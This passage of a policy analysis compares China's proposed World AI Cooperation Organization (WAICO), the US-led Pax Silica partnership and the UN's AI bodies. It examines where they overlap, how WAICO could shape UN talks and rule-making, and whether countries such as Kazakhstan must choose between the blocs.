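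Pax Silica promotes joint projects and export controls, and gives its members access to shared investment opportunities. A funding notice in July offered three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million for a platform to speed up shipments of chips, AI infrastructure and minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. Pax Silica competes more directly with WAICO than with the UN. Pax Silica and WAICO both offer governments access to AI technology, while these activities do not duplicate the UN's scientific assessments or its Dialogue.

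At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. It covers pro-innovation regulation, support for start-ups, and research, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. Helberg presented it as an alternative to "digital sovereignty", which he defined as the belief that countries should build and control every layer of the supply chain at home. He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He dismissed digital sovereignty as "synchronized mediocrity", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

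Chinese officials use the same term differently. In Geneva less than two weeks later, Jia defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides. A country could have that right and still import everything it uses, so Helberg's criticism does not really address the Chinese claim. China has also taken the idea to the UN, in a position paper for a July meeting on cybersecurity.

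The State Department then drafted a letter that would press the signatories of the AI opportunity statement on this choice. Reuters reported on the draft on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. The department wrote that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and warned, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The Jerusalem Post, which carried the Reuters report, noted that the draft did not mention China. The draft did not name WAICO either.

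The draft was undated, and the State Department had not sent it by 19 August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). There appears to be no public report of it being sent since. Officials could have softened the text, dropped it or delivered the message privately, so the draft is evidence of what some in Washington wanted to say in August and not of settled policy.

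No US official appears to have spoken about WAICO itself on the record. The State Department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The closest thing to a US position came from an official who anonymously described to Reuters "an initiative designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". The official doubted that countries could join it and still be credible as trusted partners in another technology ecosystem. By that account, WAICO competes with the US-led partnership. The US government has offered no view on whether it also weakens the UN.

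## Where the two bodies could support or undercut each other

Officials have said little in public about how WAICO might weaken the UN's work on AI. Analysts have made more specific arguments about the tasks that WAICO and the UN share, China's influence over UN talks, WAICO's power to make rules, and its chances of outlasting the UN's Dialogue.

### Shared tasks and gaps

The table compares WAICO's functions with UN bodies and with UN proposals that states have not yet carried out. It omits two functions, promoting convergence with the UN process and cooperating with other organizations, because they concern WAICO's relations with others.

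| Task | At the UN | In WAICO | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The Scientific Panel's annual report | Scientific cooperation, but no assessment | No rival to the UN |
| Policy dialogue | The Global Dialogue, open to every state | Coordination of members' strategies and rules | Overlap |
| Standards | ITU and other existing bodies; no standards exchange yet | Alignment of members' technical standards | Possible overlap |
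| Capacity-building | UN agencies' programmes and a network in preparation | Training, technical cooperation and joint research | Fills a gap, but could duplicate the network |
| Funding for poorer countries | A proposed fund | Contributions to WAICO's own budget | Gap remains |
| Matching supply and demand | No dedicated platform | A platform for members | No UN counterpart |

WAICO could help most with capacity-building. Uruguay's delegation spoke at the Geneva Dialogue for the Group of 77 (2026), the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. It said that help should go beyond "isolated training activities" and strengthen universities, research centres and regulators. It also asked for technology transfer and fair access to data. A permanent organization with a budget could provide some of this without taking anything away from the UN.

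But it isn't clear how much WAICO will add to what China already offers through channels that don't depend on it. China plans to provide its 5,000 training places through cooperation centres in other groupings, including ASEAN, the African Union and BRICS, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that some participants at a forum held by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) on 23 July suggested that China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open-source models than through diplomatic commitments.

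Access to Chinese AI models could become more restricted. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download the companies' model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If China then gave WAICO members easier access than other countries, membership would be more valuable, but WAICO would look less like a supplement to a UN effort meant for everyone.

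The matching platform has no UN counterpart today, but the Group of 77 wants the Global Dialogue to facilitate partnerships, identify opportunities for technical cooperation and improve access to expertise. The Dialogue's two-day annual meeting could introduce a ministry to a supplier, but it could hardly manage requests all year, as a WAICO secretariat could. The Dialogue and the platform would complement each other if WAICO opened the platform to non-members, but if it served only members, the UN would have a reason to build its own.

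Policy dialogue is the clearest case of duplication. Chinese officials have emphasized training and practical projects, but *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO*, published by the country's telecommunications regulator (ART), describes an organization "dedicated to coordinating international public policies on AI". At least one signatory therefore expects WAICO to do work similar to the Dialogue's. The Council's first work programme and budget will show which expectation is right. If most of the money goes to training and computing power, the overlap with the UN will be small.

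### Influence over UN talks

Arindrajit Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expected China to build a preliminary consensus in WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Basu, a digital sovereignty researcher at Leiden University, wrote this for the Carnegie Endowment in May, two months before the signing. He predicted that WAICO would "complement" China's efforts at the UN, which is different from complementing the UN. He sees those efforts as a way to spread a state-centred approach to AI that gives less weight to individual liberties.

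The Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. If WAICO's members had already agreed, for example, on wording that favoured state control over data, up to 38 delegations could propose it together, and governments without a position of their own might accept it.

Coordination of this kind is normal at the UN. In Geneva, a European Commission official spoke for the EU and all its member states, and Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China. It would be just as acceptable for WAICO's members to agree on a position in advance. Treating that position as final would be a problem, because countries outside WAICO could then take part in the Dialogue but would have little influence on the result.

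China also has other ways to influence the UN. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia co-chair a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which has 80 members, counting both countries and UN entities. Basu credits this group with introducing the resolution, but it appears to have started work only in December 2024, after the Assembly adopted the text. China also works with the Group of 77, which has more than 130 members.

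WAICO's 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, so it is a weaker voting bloc than the Group of 77. It could be more useful for drafting texts, because the Group of 77 needs wording that suits more than 130 governments, while WAICO will have fewer members and a permanent secretariat in Shanghai. China could prepare a text there and then seek wider support through the larger groups. This makes Basu's prediction plausible, but WAICO would probably add only modestly to China's existing influence.

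Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. That claim is now out of date because most of WAICO's 38 signatories are developing countries, although a signature without ratification is limited support. Basu's related claim that developing countries are unlikely to adopt China's whole vision of AI governance has held up better. The Group of 77's July statement calls the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI and does not mention WAICO.

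Some signatories also still rely on American technology. Cameroon is piloting a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe, the head of its IT agency told Semafor. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, the director general of the country's ICT Commission, said that "America leads the pack". He is developing a national model that local start-ups could build on with either Chinese or American AI. Neither official sounded ready to let China decide his country's AI policy, though two officials do not speak for all 38 governments.

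The New York session in May 2027 will be the first good test of Basu's prediction, if WAICO's Council has met by then. Identical proposals from WAICO members would support it, especially if the proposals differed from what those governments said in Geneva. Open disagreement between China and members such as Brazil or South Africa would count against it.

### The power to make rules

Magliveras suggests that firm WAICO rules would carry weight at the UN, but he assumes that WAICO could adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without negotiating another treaty. The UN has no AI treaty under discussion. He also thinks the UN should have regulated AI itself and is not surprised that newcomers want to take over that role.

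But the founding treaty does not clearly give WAICO this power. An international organization can generally bind its members only if they have agreed to be bound, expressly or by clear implication. The World Health Organization's constitution, for example, allows its assembly to adopt certain health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out. WAICO's closest function is to "align and coordinate" strategies, rules and standards. Magliveras cites no article that makes the Council's decisions on those matters binding, and a government that disagreed with a WAICO rule would have good grounds to say it had never agreed to be bound.

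In Shanghai, however, Xi Jinping pledged to help align global rules and technical standards through WAICO, Semafor reported. Chatham House sees the organization as a way for China to lead the drafting of international rules and norms for AI use. WAICO could do much of this with non-binding guidelines, which members could copy into their own laws or procurement contracts.

Western states would have no duty to follow these rules, because a treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it. The EU would be particularly hard to persuade. In its statement at the Dialogue (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026), the EU pointed to its own risk-based AI law, called for companies and civil society to take part in governance, and stressed that the Scientific Panel must be independent. A text from a Council in which the EU has no vote would not meet those expectations.

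Binding agreements are hard for Western states to conclude too. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. Nearly two years later, Magliveras noted that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. WAICO's rules might therefore face little competition from other AI treaties, but governments outside the organization might still not accept them.

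China can win wider acceptance for rules it proposes by working through the UN. It recently led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving after a workshop in Shanghai, and all the major car-making powers supported their adoption, according to Semafor. Although the rules began with China, the other powers could negotiate and approve them in a UN forum. WAICO will probably need the UN in the same way if it wants its rules to matter outside its membership. This gives China a practical reason to keep UN forums working, but also a reason to influence them.

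Chinese technology could spread Chinese standards without any decision by WAICO. Developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, according to figures Chatham House cites. *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) warns that adoption of cheap Chinese models could entrench Chinese standards and raise costs for American companies. WAICO could speed this up by training officials on Chinese systems and matching governments with Chinese suppliers.

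Technical dependence is a more realistic concern here than political control. A ministry that builds its services around one family of models may find it hard to switch. Basu also warns that Chinese models might censor content wherever they are used. But users who have a model's weights can change many of its restrictions, as the analyst Samm Sacks has argued. Downloading a model also does not commit a government to follow China's laws or support its position at the UN.

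The Council's rules of procedure should clarify WAICO's legal powers. If the rules make guidelines binding on members that voted against them, Magliveras's scenario will become much more likely. If WAICO issues voluntary guidance and submits it to UN bodies, other states can use what they like and reject the rest.

### Staying power

WAICO will not need periodic renewal once the treaty is in force, whereas the UN's two AI bodies face the 2027 review. Participants at the Brookings-CEPS forum also noted that the Panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue has only one more scheduled session. If the Dialogue ended, governments that wanted a regular meeting on AI might turn to WAICO simply because it still existed.

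A permanent organization can still become inactive. Magliveras thinks that WAICO's future will be "in the balance" unless ratifications rise substantially, and that some members might otherwise consider leaving. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, suggests watching whether more states join. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that China planned to expand the membership greatly, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was still inviting states in November. But growth has slowed. Eight states signed in the two weeks after the ceremony, and the total then rose by only one in more than three months. Ratifications and payments will be better signs of commitment than further signatures.

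WAICO's signatories can also help to preserve the UN's bodies. Their 38 votes would be useful in the General Assembly if the United States opposed renewal. The Group of 77, to which most of them belong, has said it wants the Dialogue to become the main UN platform connecting evidence, policy and implementation. If China and its partners support a long renewal with adequate staff, that will be strong evidence that WAICO complements the UN. China's promises of support will look much less convincing if these countries accept a weaker Dialogue while building up WAICO.

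Speakers at the Brookings-CEPS forum described WAICO as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had few high-level signatories and few African participants. The forum summarized its discussion without naming speakers, so it isn't clear how many participants shared this view.

The remark about Africa is misleading because Africa is one of the best-represented regions in WAICO, although most African states have not signed. ITEdgeNews lists ten African members: Algeria, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. The original 29 signatories also included ten African states, more than a third of the total. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed a week after the forum, bringing the total to at least 13 of Africa's 54 UN members.

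The point about rank is partly right. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But of the eight states that signed in late July, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. The other six relied on diplomats based in China, Fudan University reported. Their use of diplomats may reflect a lack of political interest, or simply convenience. A diplomat with the right authority can sign as validly as a minister.

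The criticism about commitments is stronger. WAICO has set no contribution amounts, and the main training pledge does not depend on the organization. China's and Russia's steps towards ratification show that they want more than a ceremony, but those steps do not yet provide anyone with courses or computers. It was fair to call WAICO "optics" in July, and it will remain fair until the organization has a budget and projects.

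### Must states choose?

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai three weeks later. Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed both times, as the Chinese ministry's account and the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) show. According to RUSI, Kazakhstan wanted technology from both the United States and China and a say in the rules.

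The draft US letter would have challenged this arrangement, and a US official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways". But the draft did not define a conflicting commitment or specify a penalty, according to an analysis summarized in bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026). The United States could restrict exports of advanced chips. It previously used chip access as leverage with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States. Kazakhstan also has leverage, because the United States wants its critical minerals. In November, the title of an Astana Times article still described Kazakhstan's two AI partnerships as current (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*).

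Kazakhstan is an unusual case. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories of the Pax Silica declaration. They include:

- the seven founders, including the United States, Japan and South Korea;
- Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines and Qatar;
- the ten that joined in June: the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American states (Panama, El Salvador, Costa Rica, Chile and Argentina) and Kazakhstan.

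Of these 22, only Kazakhstan appears among the 30 WAICO signatories checked, out of a total of 38. In August, bne IntelliNews wrote that Kazakhstan was "thought" to be the only country in both, and Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* stated this without qualification. The other eight signatories include seven Asian states, so a second match is possible, but it would contradict the Azattyq Asia report.

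This small overlap does not prove that countries feel forced to choose. Pax Silica looks for partners with chips, minerals, capital or important ports, and many WAICO signatories may have little that it needs. Lesotho's absence from Pax Silica probably does not signal loyalty to China. Kazakhstan has joined both, but a country without valuable minerals might find it harder to resist US pressure.

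The United States can also deepen its partnership without expelling anyone. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed another declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The United States could use smaller agreements like this one to reserve the most sensitive cooperation for its closest partners while keeping countries such as Kazakhstan in the wider group.

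Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has so far required its members to give up work at the UN. El Salvador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue within days of joining Pax Silica, and South Korea, a founder of Pax Silica, will co-chair the second. Kazakhstan and Togo, both WAICO members, belong to the AI for Good Global Commission. The head of ITU helped launch the commission in July, and it also includes executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic.
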